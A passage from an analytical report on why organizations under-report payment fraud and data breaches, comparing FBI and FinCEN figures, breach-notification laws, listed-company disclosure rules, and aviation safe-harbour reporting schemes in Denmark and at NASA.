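Insurance may give a firm a reason to report after the money is gone. Commercial crime policies, which can cover fraudulent transfers, commonly require the policyholder to notify the police if a loss appears to involve a crime. The chance of freezing a transfer fades within days, while an insurance claim keeps its value for longer, subject to the insurer's deadlines. This incentive does not apply if the firm is uninsured or its loss is below the deductible. A report to local police may also satisfy the insurer without reaching the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

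There is little evidence on how many reports these conditions produce. Kemp and colleagues found no clear effect of cyber insurance on reporting in Britain, but this is weak evidence about payment fraud, because a crime policy may cover fraudulent transfers instead. A better test would compare insured and uninsured firms that had lost similar amounts to business email compromise.

The evidence is consistent with firms reporting BEC because they hope to recover money, but does not show that this is their reason. At least the firms that notice the fraud in time have this incentive, which also fits the Dutch finding that companies report marketplace fraud more often than ransomware. The number of complaints did not clearly change after the creation of the FBI's recovery team, the one event that might have revealed how strong the incentive is.

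### What banks report

Banks' reports to FinCEN can be used to check IC3's figures. An American bank must file a suspicious activity report on any completed or attempted transaction of $5,000 or more if it suspects a crime. This duty applies even if the victim doesn't contact the police, so the victim's embarrassment matters less.

In 2018 banks filed nearly 14,000 reports about business email compromise, covering an average of $301 million a month, or about $3.6 billion over the year. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received about 6,000 more complaints than there were bank reports, but recorded only about $1.3 billion in losses. The average was about $258,000 per bank report and $64,000 per IC3 complaint.

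The figures differ mainly because IC3 counts money lost, while FinCEN counts attempted theft, including payments that banks stopped. If a criminal persuades a firm to wire $1 million and the bank blocks the transfer, FinCEN's total rises by $1 million but IC3's loss total doesn't change, even if the firm files a complaint. The FBI has also used a broader measure, "exposed" losses, which combines actual and attempted thefts. It put exposed losses from BEC at $12 billion worldwide between October 2013 and May 2018, and FinCEN found that growth in its own figures closely matched growth in that measure.

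The $1.3 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI equals 36% of the $3.6 billion in the banks' reports, but the banks' total includes failed attempts, so victims may have reported more than 36% of their losses. If 40% of the money in the banks' reports reached criminals, victims reported 90% of their losses (36 ÷ 40). If 80% did, they reported only 45% (36 ÷ 80). FinCEN did not publish the share of attempts that succeeded, so these figures don't show whether victims reported most of their losses.

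IC3 also takes complaints of any size, while banks need not report a theft below $5,000. IC3's *2018 Internet Crime Report* describes a rise that year in cases where a fake boss asked an employee to buy gift cards. This helps explain why IC3 had more cases with a lower average loss. In FinCEN's 2017 sample, the average transaction comes to about $92,000, but the total for that year comes to about $260,000 per report. Some reports must cover several transactions, or a few very large thefts must account for much of the total. FinCEN's figures may also count a transfer twice if both the sending and receiving banks report it.

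Bank reports are also incomplete, because a bank often learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer says so. A firm that hides the fraud from its bank may be missing from both sources. FinCEN's 2023 analysis of BEC trends covered only real estate, according to JD Supra, so 2018 is the most recent year for this comparison.

### Which cases IC3 over- and under-represents

IC3's BEC figures probably over-represent thefts that a victim in the United States noticed within days and that involved enough money to be worth trying to recover. They also include many individuals, such as home buyers tricked into wiring a deposit, and the FBI's published total does not separate them from firms. Some victims file more than once. The 24,768 complaints in 2025 must therefore have come from a smaller number of organizations.

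Firms probably under-report frauds they discover late, because they have less to gain from a report. Fake invoices are the main concern, since a firm may discover that it paid the wrong account only when the real supplier asks for its money, weeks after the 72 hours have passed. An employee who receives a strange request from the chief executive can check it the same day by asking. Fake invoices and similar supplier frauds made up 39% of the BEC cases in FinCEN's 2018 sample, up from 30% in 2017, while impersonation of executives fell from 33% to 12%. The average fake-invoice transaction in 2017 was also larger, at about $125,000, compared with $50,000 for executive impersonation. If late discovery discourages reporting, IC3 misses more of the type of BEC that has been growing and costs victims more.

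IC3 probably also misses failed attempts, losses that a bank quickly reversed and thefts from firms outside the United States. In 2025 it received only 4,106 complaints from Britain about online crime of every kind. Deceptions aimed at getting data or a job rather than money are probably missing even more often, since there are no funds for the kill chain to freeze. The complaints IC3 does receive rarely describe the method in full. Only 135 of the BEC complaints in 2025 mentioned AI.

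## Do breach-notification laws make organizations disclose more?

Breach-notification laws require organizations that have exposed personal data to report it even when they have nothing to gain, whereas a firm that complains to the FBI usually wants its money back. California's law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every American state had one, though the rules differ.

### How the laws work

Suppose a payroll clerk emails the names and Social Security numbers of 900 employees, 600 of whom live in California, to a criminal posing as the chief executive. The employer has lost no money, but it now has legal duties that depend on six features of the law. Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, counted how many states had each feature in the mid-2010s. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*,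 gave examples of the fines.

| Feature | What it settles | How American states differed |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which events start the duty | Usually an outsider acquiring names together with Social Security, license or account numbers; in some states, merely gaining access to them |
| Risk threshold | Whether a firm may stay silent if it thinks harm is unlikely | 39 states allowed this |
| Deadline | How soon the firm must send notices | 7 states set a number of days, usually 30 or 45; the others required notice without unreasonable delay |
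| Recipient | Who must hear about it | Affected people everywhere, the attorney general in 22 states, and credit agencies in 31 if the breach was large |
| Publication | Whether anyone can read the notice | 7 attorneys general published notices |
| Penalty | What silence can cost | 26 states capped the fine, for instance at $10,000 in Arizona and $500,000 in Florida; 16 let customers sue |

A firm must follow the law of the state where each affected person lives, wherever the firm is based. The employer in the example must follow California's law for 600 employees and other states' laws for the rest. It must also notify California's attorney general, who since 2012 has required notice of any breach affecting more than 500 Californians and publishes the notices. None of these duties would have applied if the clerk had instead wired $900,000 to the criminal.

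A notification law could change how many breaches firms report, how many breaches happen and how much harm consumers suffer. The number of reported breaches depends on both of the first two. Suppose firms in one state suffer 100 breaches a year and report 30. After a new law, they improve their security, suffer 80 breaches and report 40. Reported breaches have risen by a third, although actual breaches have fallen by a fifth. For this reason, Romanosky and colleagues studied identity theft instead of using reported counts to estimate the laws' effect on breaches.

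### Reports before and after the duty

Australia made notification compulsory in 2018 for breaches likely to cause serious harm. Maddocks' *OAIC releases Notifiable Data Breaches Scheme 12-month insights report*, a law firm's summary of the regulator's figures, gives 964 notified breaches between April 2018 and March 2019, an increase of 712%, which implies about 119 in the year before notification became compulsory. The number of breaches is very unlikely to have grown eightfold in a year, so most of the increase must have come from organizations that would previously not have told the regulator.

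The number then grew slowly. OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025* reports 1,205 notifications for that year, 25% more than in the scheme's first year. Annan Boag, a manager at the regulator, attributed the previous record, in 2024, partly to continuing security problems and partly to organizations getting better at detecting and reporting breaches. The jump in 2018 is good evidence that a legal duty raises reporting, but it doesn't show what share of breaches organizations still keep quiet, because nobody knows how many they notice.

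The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and extends the notification duty to every organization that controls personal data. Bisogni and Asghari (2020) compared Dutch and American figures in *More Than a Suspect*. Dutch organizations sent their regulator 20,881 breach reports in 2018. The Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC), a non-profit that lists breaches once they become public, recorded 1,244 for the whole United States. Per employer, the Dutch rate was more than 500 times the American one.

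Carelessness surely doesn't explain the whole 500-fold gap between the Dutch and American figures. The Dutch figure includes every notice to the regulator, while the American one includes only breaches that the public learned about. Bisogni and Asghari think that European firms also report more freely because regulators keep the notices private, so a firm that is unsure whether it must report loses little by doing so. European fines are also roughly a hundred times as large as American ones, which could encourage reporting too. But German employers, under the same regulation, reported at only about a sixth of the Dutch rate. How regulators apply a law and what firms in a country consider normal probably matter as much as the law's wording.

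American evidence on reporting is weaker because many states passed their laws before anyone was counting breaches carefully. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) cites Nieuwesteeg's finding that the laws significantly increased notifications between 2005 and 2012, although the overall rate stayed extremely low.

### Whether publication makes firms report more

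In 2014 the attorneys general of California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont published the breach notices they received. Bisogni and colleagues found that these notices accounted for about 40% of the breaches on the ITRC's list that year, although the four states had only 14% of the country's firms. On the face of it, the list included about four times as many breaches per firm in those states as elsewhere (40 ÷ 14 = 2.86, compared with 60 ÷ 86 = 0.70).

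Bisogni and colleagues collected 430 notices, and 311 of these matched breaches on the ITRC's list of 783, or 40%. That figure measures how much of the national record four public archives could supply. It is weak evidence of how firms in those states behaved, and doesn't mean they were four times as candid. A Texas retailer with a few customers in New Hampshire has to write to New Hampshire's attorney general, so its breach appears among that state's notices. Where a notice gave the number of New Hampshire or Maryland residents affected, the median was six. Some of these were tiny breaches, but many probably came from firms whose customers mostly lived elsewhere.

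For a fairer comparison, Bisogni and colleagues also assigned 1,502 breaches from 2014 and 2015 to the state where each organization had its headquarters, and adjusted for the number of firms in five sectors. They then estimated how each feature of the law changed the number of known breaches.

| Feature of the law | Change in known breaches | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general receives and publishes notices | +43% | +7% to +93% |
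| Attorney general receives notices but doesn't publish them | +5% | −14% to +28% |
| Firms must tell credit agencies | +34% | +11% to +61% |
| Firms may skip notice if they think harm unlikely | −21% | −35% to −3% |
| Law caps the fine | −5% | −20% to +12% |
| Customers may sue over a missing notice | +13% | −6% to +35% |

Publishing breach notices clearly increased the number of publicly known breaches, but it may not have made firms any more willing to report. A notice that stays in an attorney general's files reaches the ITRC's list only if a customer or journalist reveals the breach. Firms could therefore send twice as many unpublished notices with little effect on the list.

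The size of the breaches also suggests that publication mainly made notices easier to find. The median breach on the list involved 2,929 records in states where firms had to notify neither the attorney general nor the credit agencies, and 6,000 where they had to notify only an attorney general who didn't publish the notices. The medians were smallest in states that published them. The press will often learn of a breach affecting thousands of people from one of those people, but the public may never hear of a small breach unless a regulator posts the notice.

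The effect of telling credit agencies is harder to explain. The agencies might spread the news, or their warnings might lead more customers to contact the press. Bisogni and colleagues also suggest that firms fear being caught misleading other businesses as well as their customers. Only the last explanation would mean firms disclosed more, and the data cannot distinguish it from the others.

The model assumes that firms in the same sector suffer breaches at the same rate in every state. It also treats states as separate, but a notice published in New Hampshire can reveal a breach at a New York company and raise New York's count. This would make the model understate how much publication adds to the national record.

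Bisogni and Asghari later repeated the analysis for 2005 to 2017 with a different method. They estimated that publication raised the number of known breaches by 28% (range 16% to 40%). Passing a law raised it by an estimated 11% (range −1% to 23%), so the law alone may have had no effect on the public record.

To find out whether publication changes firms' behavior, researchers would need the number of notices a regulator received before and after it began publishing them. Neither study used such figures. If Bisogni and Asghari are right about why Europeans report so freely, publication might reduce the number of notices firms send while increasing the number the public can see.

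### Exemptions, deadlines and fines

The exemption for harmless breaches probably reduces disclosure, because a firm that uses it need not tell anyone. Bisogni and colleagues estimated that it removes about a fifth of breaches from the public record. They also estimated that the public would have learned of 1,264 breaches in 2015, instead of 781, if every state had abolished the exemption, published its notices and required firms to tell the credit agencies. This second estimate assumes that each feature of the law caused the difference they attributed to it in their model. Many of the extra breaches might also have been trivial, since the exemption is meant to exclude trivial ones.

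A deceived organization may find the exemption easy to use. Suppose a criminal breaks into the mailbox of a firm's accountant, sends a customer false bank details and collects the payment. The mailbox also contains other customers' records. The firm can reason that the criminal wanted only the payment, conclude that harm to the other customers is unlikely and notify none of them. It may be right, but it has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

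Deadlines usually start when a firm discovers the breach, so they can shorten only the delay between discovery and notice. In the notices from the four states in 2014, firms wrote to customers an average of 44 days after discovering a breach and 102 days after it happened. In *On the Evolution of Data Breach Reporting Patterns and Frequency*, Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that the time from breach to notice has been lengthening in notices from eight states. Firms may be taking longer to notice breaches or longer to admit to them. A tighter deadline helps only with slow admission, and a firm can still misstate when it discovered the breach, as some American companies appear to have done.

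Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* notes that a 2022 federal law sets a much shorter deadline, 72 hours, for companies that run critical infrastructure. The law's purpose is national security, so it requires them to report to federal regulators, who can act on incomplete information, but customers may not know what to do with a hurried letter.

Fines seem to matter less than lawmakers might hope. Neither a cap on the fine nor a right to sue made a measurable difference in Bisogni and colleagues' model, and they concluded that firms worry more about their reputation than about the legal penalty. Another possible explanation is that the fines are too small. In the earlier example of a manufacturer that discovers a theft after a month, reporting was worth $75,000 and cost $550,000, and the managers put the chance of exposure at 5%. Florida's maximum fine of $500,000 would add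 only $25,000 to the value of reporting (5% × $500,000), and Arizona's would add $500. Neither would change the decision. Much larger fines might, but the American estimates are too uncertain to show whether they would.

### Breaches and identity theft

Researchers have mostly measured harm to consumers by counting identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They compare the change in complaints in a state that passed a law with the change in a state that had not. In Kesari's illustration, complaints in Colorado fell from 92.5 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 89 in 2007, after it adopted its law. In New Mexico, which had no law, they rose from 83 to 87.5. Colorado's rate fell by 3.5 and New Mexico's rose by 4.5, so the estimated effect is 8 fewer complaints per 100,000 people. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that Colorado would have followed New Mexico's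 path without the law. To avoid relying on one neighbor, Kesari compared each state that passed a law with a weighted average of states without one, chosen so that the average closely matched the state's earlier complaints.

The next table shows the estimated effect of having any kind of notification law. The ranges for Vaaler and Greenwood are calculated from their reported standard errors.

| Researchers | Period | Known breaches | Identity-theft complaints |
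|---|---|---|---|
| Romanosky and colleagues | 2002–2009 | Not estimated | −5.7% (−6.1% in the published version) |
| Vaaler and Greenwood | 2005–2019 | −4% (−24% to +21%) | −3% (−8% to +2%) |
| Bisogni and Asghari | 2005–2017 | +11% (−1% to +23%) | −2.5% (−5.5% to +0.5%) |
| Kesari | 2000–2020 | Not estimated | −5.6% |

**Identity theft.** The researchers' conclusions differ more than their estimates, all four of which suggest a small fall in complaints. Vaaler and Greenwood conclude that the laws have done little in the long run, but they also found a drop of about 5% for 2005 to 2010 alone, close to what Romanosky and colleagues had reported. Their estimate for the whole period is smaller and not statistically significant, but its range includes every other estimate in the table. Researchers still disagree about whether a small early benefit lasted.

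The effect of each new notification law probably shrank as more states passed one, because a company with customers in many states may adopt the strictest state's rules everywhere. According to Bisogni and Asghari, about a third of American firms were in states with a notification law in 2005, and 84% were by 2008. States that acted late were often regulating companies that already sent notices, so their laws could change little. Comparing early and late states will therefore underestimate the laws' combined effect.

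The larger estimates are more plausible if breaches cause a large share of identity theft. Surveys that these researchers cite attribute between 11% and 35% of it to breaches or other leaks from businesses, although many victims don't know how a thief got their details. Bisogni and Asghari also cite a study of Secret Service prosecutions that put the share at 50%. If the true share is 11%, a 5.7% fall in all identity theft means that the laws prevented about half of the thefts that breaches cause. If it is 50%, they prevented about a ninth, which is easier to believe. Notices might also prevent thefts unrelated to the breach, for example if people respond by freezing their credit records.

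Vaaler and Greenwood found that breach-notification laws had no effect on the number of breaches in a public database. The estimate isn't very precise, although they call it a precise zero, since it ranges from a fall of 24% to a rise of 21%. For the number of records exposed, they treated changes below 36% of a standard deviation as negligible. Because they measured records on a logarithmic scale, almost any change smaller than 5.7-fold would count as negligible.

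The count also depends on both how many breaches occur and what share of them firms report. If a law made firms report 11% more of their breaches and cut the breaches themselves by 10%, the number on the public record would barely change (1.11 × 0.90 ≈ 1.00). Vaaler and Greenwood tried to address this by excluding breaches the database took from attorneys general, and still found no effect. But a new law can also add breaches to the record through news reports prompted by letters to customers.

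Research comparing individual firms before and after their states passed notification laws, by contrast, found that breaches fell significantly, especially at firms that relied on sensitive customer data. Firms subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. A new duty to report should raise the number of recorded breaches, so the fall is hard to attribute to better reporting. Greater secrecy could explain the fall, but not why firms hired specialists. The laws may therefore have improved security at firms with a lot of data to lose, while state totals, which include many other organizations, hardly changed.

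**Details of the law.** Kesari also estimated the effect of individual provisions on identity-theft complaints:

| Provision | Change in complaints |
|---|---|
| Notice required if a thief also obtains the key to encrypted data | −11.5% |
| Firms must notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Law sets a deadline in days | −9.3% |
| Firms must notify credit agencies | −7.7% |
| Customers may sue | −3.4% |
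| No exemption for harmless breaches | +4.9% |

Kesari thinks regulators and credit agencies can do more with a notice than consumers can. That is reasonable, but the effects look large. If breaches cause 11% of identity theft, a 9.6% fall in identity theft would mean that notifying a regulator prevents nearly nine in ten of those thefts. Even if breaches cause 50%, it would prevent nearly a fifth. States that strengthened their notification laws may also have been acting against identity theft in other ways.

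The last row suggests that forcing firms to report every breach does more harm than good. One possible reason is that people who receive too many notices start to ignore them, a danger that Romanosky and colleagues mention. Another is that the extra notices prompt more victims to complain to the FTC, so complaints rise while thefts do not. Kesari considers this second explanation and finds little evidence for it. An earlier regression analysis by Sullivan and Maniff, which he cites, found the opposite effect, with more identity theft in states that had the exemption. The two studies also have conflicting results on deadlines and encryption. How the exemption affects consumers is therefore unknown, though its effect on disclosure is fairly clear.

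### What a count shows once the duty is settled

Changes in the law distort comparisons of breach counts over time, so the counts are more useful when the rules stay the same. Avanzi and colleagues note that the best-known breach databases could grow even if the number of breaches didn't, because states introduced new duties, the press paid more attention and the compilers found new sources. To avoid this, the study used only the notices that eight attorneys general published under consistent rules.

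Avanzi and colleagues also corrected for late reports, using the delays in earlier quarters to estimate how many were still to come. Without such a correction, if 100 breaches happen in each quarter and firms report 40 of them within three months, the latest quarter will always appear to have 60% fewer breaches than it really had. A researcher could mistake the missing reports for an improvement. After the correction, the number of breaches was fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards in all eight states. Bisogni and Asghari, using the compiled databases, had found that known breaches grew by about 14% a year between 2005 and 2017. The periods overlap only partly, but the contrast suggests that some of that growth came from better reporting and collection.

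Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than 7 a day. When Australia's numbers jumped in 2018, the obvious cause was the new duty to report. Japanese organizations already had that duty, so the most likely explanation is a real rise in attacks.

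Some of the increase could still have other causes. After one attack on a shared supplier, hundreds of its customers may have to report, and news of a wave of attacks can lead organizations to check their systems and find older intrusions. Investigators think AI played a part in many of the October cases, but the number of reports is not enough to confirm that. The number does give a regulator an early warning, which no authority has for payment fraud because few countries require victims to report it.

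### Deceptions that expose no data

Whether a deceived organization has to notify anyone depends on what the criminal took. The next table applies the typical American rules to some common cases.

| Deception | Personal data exposed? | Duty to notify |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pay a fake invoice sent from a lookalike address | No | None |
| Staff send money after a call from a cloned voice | No | None |
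| Staff email a payroll file to an impostor | Yes | Likely |
| A criminal redirects a payment from a hijacked mailbox | Perhaps, if the mailbox holds customers' records | Depends on the trigger and the firm's view of the risk |
| An impostor gets a job and can open customer files | Perhaps, if the impostor opens or copies them | Depends on whether access alone is a trigger |

Breach notices record some deceptions. Of the 964 breaches in the first full year of Australia's scheme, Maddocks attributes 153 to phishing. More recently, Australian government bodies reported 60 breaches caused by social engineering and impersonation in six months, 46% more than in the previous six, according to Information Age's *Data breaches hit new high*. These figures can show whether criminals are using deception to obtain data more often, provided that organizations don't become much better at recognizing it.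 They don't measure how often criminals use deception to obtain money, because using a cloned voice to redirect a payment, for example, doesn't by itself lead to a breach notice.

A legislature could fill this gap by requiring organizations to report fraudulent payments above a certain amount. Australia's experience suggests that reports would rise sharply. But breach laws exist largely because outsiders need to be told so they can protect themselves, and after a payment fraud the main victim already knows. A reporting requirement would therefore have to be justified by what police, banks and other firms could do with the information, such as freezing a criminal's account before the next victim pays into it.

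### What listed companies must tell investors

Investors have their own reason to want to know when a company is deceived, because they share its losses. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened American rules on financial reporting, didn't explicitly mention data breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood note that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, set out its expectations on cybersecurity disclosure in 2018. In July 2023 the SEC adopted the rule on serious cyber incidents that led to the filings Block studied.

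Unlike a breach-notification law, this rule applies to any cyber incident that a reasonable investor would care about, even if no personal data was exposed. It could therefore cover a payment fraud, but only if the fraud counts as a cyber incident and the loss matters to the company as a whole. The first condition is easier to argue when the criminal broke into a mailbox than when an employee believed a phone call. As for the second, the average victim of business email compromise who complained to the FBI in 2025 lost about $123,000, an amount few investors in a listed company would care about.

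Even a loss as large as Arup's US$25.6 million could fall below the threshold at a large company. It is about 0.4% of the value of a $5.9 billion company, the median among the firms that Amir, Levi and Livne found had withheld news of an attack. For a company worth $200 million, it would be about 13%, and hard to leave out of a filing. The rule is thus most likely to reveal payment frauds at small listed companies, whose shares also fell most after filing. A large company could reasonably decide not to report the same fraud, although the fraud may have exposed a weakness in its controls that investors would want to know about.

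The effect on reporting is hard to measure because companies report only the incidents they consider serious enough to disclose, and outsiders don't see the rest. Researchers could look for payment frauds that later came to light through court cases or annual accounts and check whether the company had filed at the time.

Most deceived organizations, including Arup, have no traded shares, so the rule doesn't apply to them.

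## Do safe harbours, confidentiality and leniency increase reporting?

Breach-notification laws and the rules for listed companies don't cover most payment frauds, so a deceived organization can usually choose whether to report one. Governments can influence that choice by promising safe harbour, confidentiality or leniency to those that report.

| Promise | What the reporter no longer has to fear | What can still happen |
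|---|---|---|
| No penalty | A fine or disciplinary action over the event | Lawsuits and bad publicity |
| No use of the report as evidence | Its own words turning up in court | A case built on other evidence |
| Secrecy | Customers and competitors finding out | A penalty, if the recipient has the power to impose one |
| A lower fine | Part of the penalty | The rest of the penalty, and lawsuits |
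| Money back | Bearing the whole loss | Everything else |

Reynard, who ran an aviation reporting system at NASA, gives the legal terms for two of these protections in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. Transactional immunity waives the penalty, and use immunity bars using the report against the person who made it. Most of the useful evidence comes from aviation. An air traffic controller who lets two aircraft come too close is in much the same position as an employee who pays a fake invoice. Nobody else may have noticed the mistake, and admitting it could end a career.

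### Denmark's law for pilots and controllers

Until 2001, Danish pilots who reported a mistake could be prosecuted, and the press could obtain their reports. According to GAIN, an international network for sharing aviation safety information, the chairman of the air traffic controllers' association went on prime-time television in 2000 to describe the obstacles to reporting. Parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001, and the new system began that August.

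Danish law requires pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and airports to report certain events, and failing to do so is an offense. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is protected from prosecution and discipline over the event, unless it was an accident or involved sabotage or substance abuse. Reports are confidential, and officials who break that confidentiality can be punished. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), if a pilot reports a situation that a controller caused, the controller is protected as long as he reports it too, so he has good reason to report whenever someone else may have noticed.

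Danish controllers filed 980 reports in the new system's first year, compared with 15 the year before. This 65-fold increase greatly overstates the change in candor, because the new system also covered events that controllers had seldom reported, such as equipment failures and departures from procedure. The earlier 15 were all losses of separation, meaning that aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. Reports of these rose to between 40 and 50. That roughly threefold increase is too large to be chance, and Danish airspace is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in a year, so controllers probably became more willing to report.

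Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (ICAO, 2003), a paper that Denmark presented to the United Nations' aviation agency. The increase lasted. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official at the Danish regulator, gives an average of about 3,700 reports a year from all groups up to March 2007, slightly more than the 3,617 received in 2002.

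However, reporting before the law was unusually low. Christensen says that in 1997 the regulator had to reveal the contents of reports under the freedom of information act, and that by 1998 the number of reports had halved since 1996. If pilots' reports also halved and had not recovered by 2001, a 75% increase would have brought them to only about 88% of the 1996 level (0.5 × 1.75). Part of the gain may therefore have been a recovery from the drop that followed the broken promise of confidentiality.

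It is also unclear which part of the law increased reporting. Denmark introduced the duty to report, the immunity and the secrecy together, and its air traffic control company, Naviair, added a briefing campaign, a new investigation department and feedback to everyone who reported. Feedback alone may have made a difference, since hospital residents also reported more after they began hearing what happened to their reports. The Danish case is good evidence that these measures together increase reporting, but it can't show whether immunity would do so without the duty.

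### When the promise of secrecy fails

Something similar happened in the Netherlands. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines aircraft abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because another plane was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, which found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon, a journalist at FlightGlobal, reported that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, believed the prosecution halved the number of incident reports, even though it led to no penalty.

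Dekker and Laursen say that reports generally rise sharply when a system becomes confidential and fall steeply, or stop, when a court case threatens to expose the people who made them. Part of their evidence comes from Denmark, so it is not wholly independent, and none of these comparisons has a control group. Still, reports fell by half in two countries after different breaches of trust, so coincidence is a poor explanation.

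A firm would react to the risk of a leak in the same way. In the earlier example of a manufacturer that discovers a $2 million fraud a month late, staying silent had an expected cost of $75,000 because the firm might be exposed. Confidential reporting combined with a safe harbour cut the cost of reporting to $50,000, so the firm reported. But that assumed the report would stay secret. A leak would lose the firm $400,000 in business, so a 10% chance of one raises the expected cost of reporting by $40,000, to $90,000, and the firm stays silent. It would report only if the chance of a leak were below about 6%, which is the $25,000 difference between the original two costs divided by $400,000.

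### Why NASA receives pilots' reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Similarly, a company that spots a fake invoice and warns only its own accounts department leaves its competitors exposed to the same fraud.

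In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program that offered a limited waiver of penalties, but the program failed. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, attributes the failure partly to an earlier study of near collisions, in which pilots and others believed the FAA had manipulated or omitted the data they provided. They also did not want to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

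In April 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over as an intermediary. Its analysts read each report, telephone the reporter if they need more detail, and then remove everything that could identify anyone. They return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, as proof of filing, and destroy the original. This protects reporters better than a promise of secrecy, because NASA then has no name to give to a court or a newspaper. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the name attached.

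The designers expected about 2,000 reports a year and received more than 5,000. Both the FAA and NASA versions offered to waive penalties, so sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA probably explains much of the difference. But the FAA also won the support of pilots' and controllers' organizations, which then encouraged their members to take part.

The waiver became narrower in 1979. Until then, a report protected everyone involved in the event. Since then it has protected only the person who files it, and the FAA can still record a violation even when it imposes no penalty. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the current conditions:

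- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that he or she reported within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she became aware of it or should have done.

Corporate disclosure rules could usefully refer to when a company should have discovered a cyberattack, because some American companies appear to have misstated when they did.

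Reporting to NASA grew after broad immunity ended in 1979, which suggests that broad immunity wasn't essential. NASA received about 16,000 reports in the first three years and more than 297,000 in the first 19, which implies roughly 17,500 a year after the change. Reynard concluded that a system might succeed without transactional immunity but that use immunity is essential. The growth is consistent with his first claim, but it can't show whether use immunity is essential, because NASA has never withdrawn it.

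The later growth in reports is weaker evidence about the effect of immunity. NASA received about 8,800 reports a month in 2023 and now generally receives over 10,000, although the conditions for immunity have changed little since 1979. Online forms have made filing easier, and airlines' own safety programs now forward reports electronically. The count also depends on how much people fly, and it fell by 39% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, notes that about 42% of reports involve no rule violation, so many people report without needing protection, though many of those who filed the other 58% may need it.

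Nobody knows what share of pilots' mistakes goes unreported, but there is an estimate for collisions with birds and other wildlife, which are seldom anyone's fault. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study which found that 91% of those involving commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA, far more than the 7% of defrauded British businesses that told law enforcement. Airlines have routine ways to report, and wildlife collisions cause little embarrassment, so the comparison can't show which of the two explains the higher rate.

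### Whether immunity protects the careless

The most common objection to safe harbours is that they let negligent people escape the consequences. Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, made this argument in 1979 when he tried to abolish the waiver. The FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but immunity had blocked another 116, or about a quarter of the total. Bond thought pilots were using the system as insurance against penalties, and said one airline had given its pilots blank NASA forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

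John Burton, a congressman who chaired the subcommittee overseeing the FAA, disputed the figures. He found that the FAA had failed to ask NASA in time whether a report existed in 28% of the blocked cases, and that the FAA's own equipment or procedures had been deficient in another 40%. That leaves about 37 of the 116 cases in which immunity alone may have let a pilot off. The system's managers also examined about 3,300 of the FAA's inquiries from 1978 and found that only 175 matched a report. At least 21 of those involved deliberate acts or other matters the waiver did not cover, but FAA staff had not pursued them.

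The dispute ended in the compromise of 1979, and its exclusions best answer the objection. The American waiver does not cover deliberate violations or crimes. The Danish law also excludes gross negligence, and an employer can still retrain a controller or take him off duty, as long as the purpose isn't to punish. Eurocontrol's *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting & Assessment* (2006) points out that few unsafe acts are deliberate, so these exclusions keep out little information. An employee who believes a cloned voice has also made an honest mistake.

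The reply works less well for companies. A pilot whose mistake endangers passengers is usually in danger too. A company that neglects its security can expose customers' data at little risk to itself, and if a prompt report wiped out its liability, the customers would bear the losses. Use immunity is a reasonable compromise. The company's report can't be used against it, but customers can still sue and regulators can still investigate using evidence from other sources.

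Aviation's protections also exclude accidents and apply only to events that could have led to disaster but didn't. The equivalent in fraud is a fake invoice that someone spots before paying, or a call from a cloned voice that arouses suspicion. A payment of HK$200 million to criminals is closer to an accident. Aviation therefore shows that protection can encourage people to report near misses, which is valuable because near misses are far more common than disasters and reveal the same methods. But it is only indirect evidence about whether protection would get firms that have lost money to report it.

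### From people to companies

The Federal Railroad Administration copied NASA's system for American railways and had NASA run it. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and that some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. The railway system kept the neutral recipient and the confidentiality, but never won the industry's support.

One likely reason is that a different party had to make the decision. A pilot can send a form to NASA without asking the airline. A railway worker can use the railway system only if the employer has joined, and employers see little benefit in joining. Deceived organizations resemble the railways in this respect. A finance employee may want to tell someone about a fake call, but the company decides whether to tell the police. Protecting individuals can encourage employees to tell their managers, as no-blame policies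 seem to do in hospitals. To encourage the company to tell an authority, the protection has to address the company's own fears, which are more about customers and lawsuits than about discipline.

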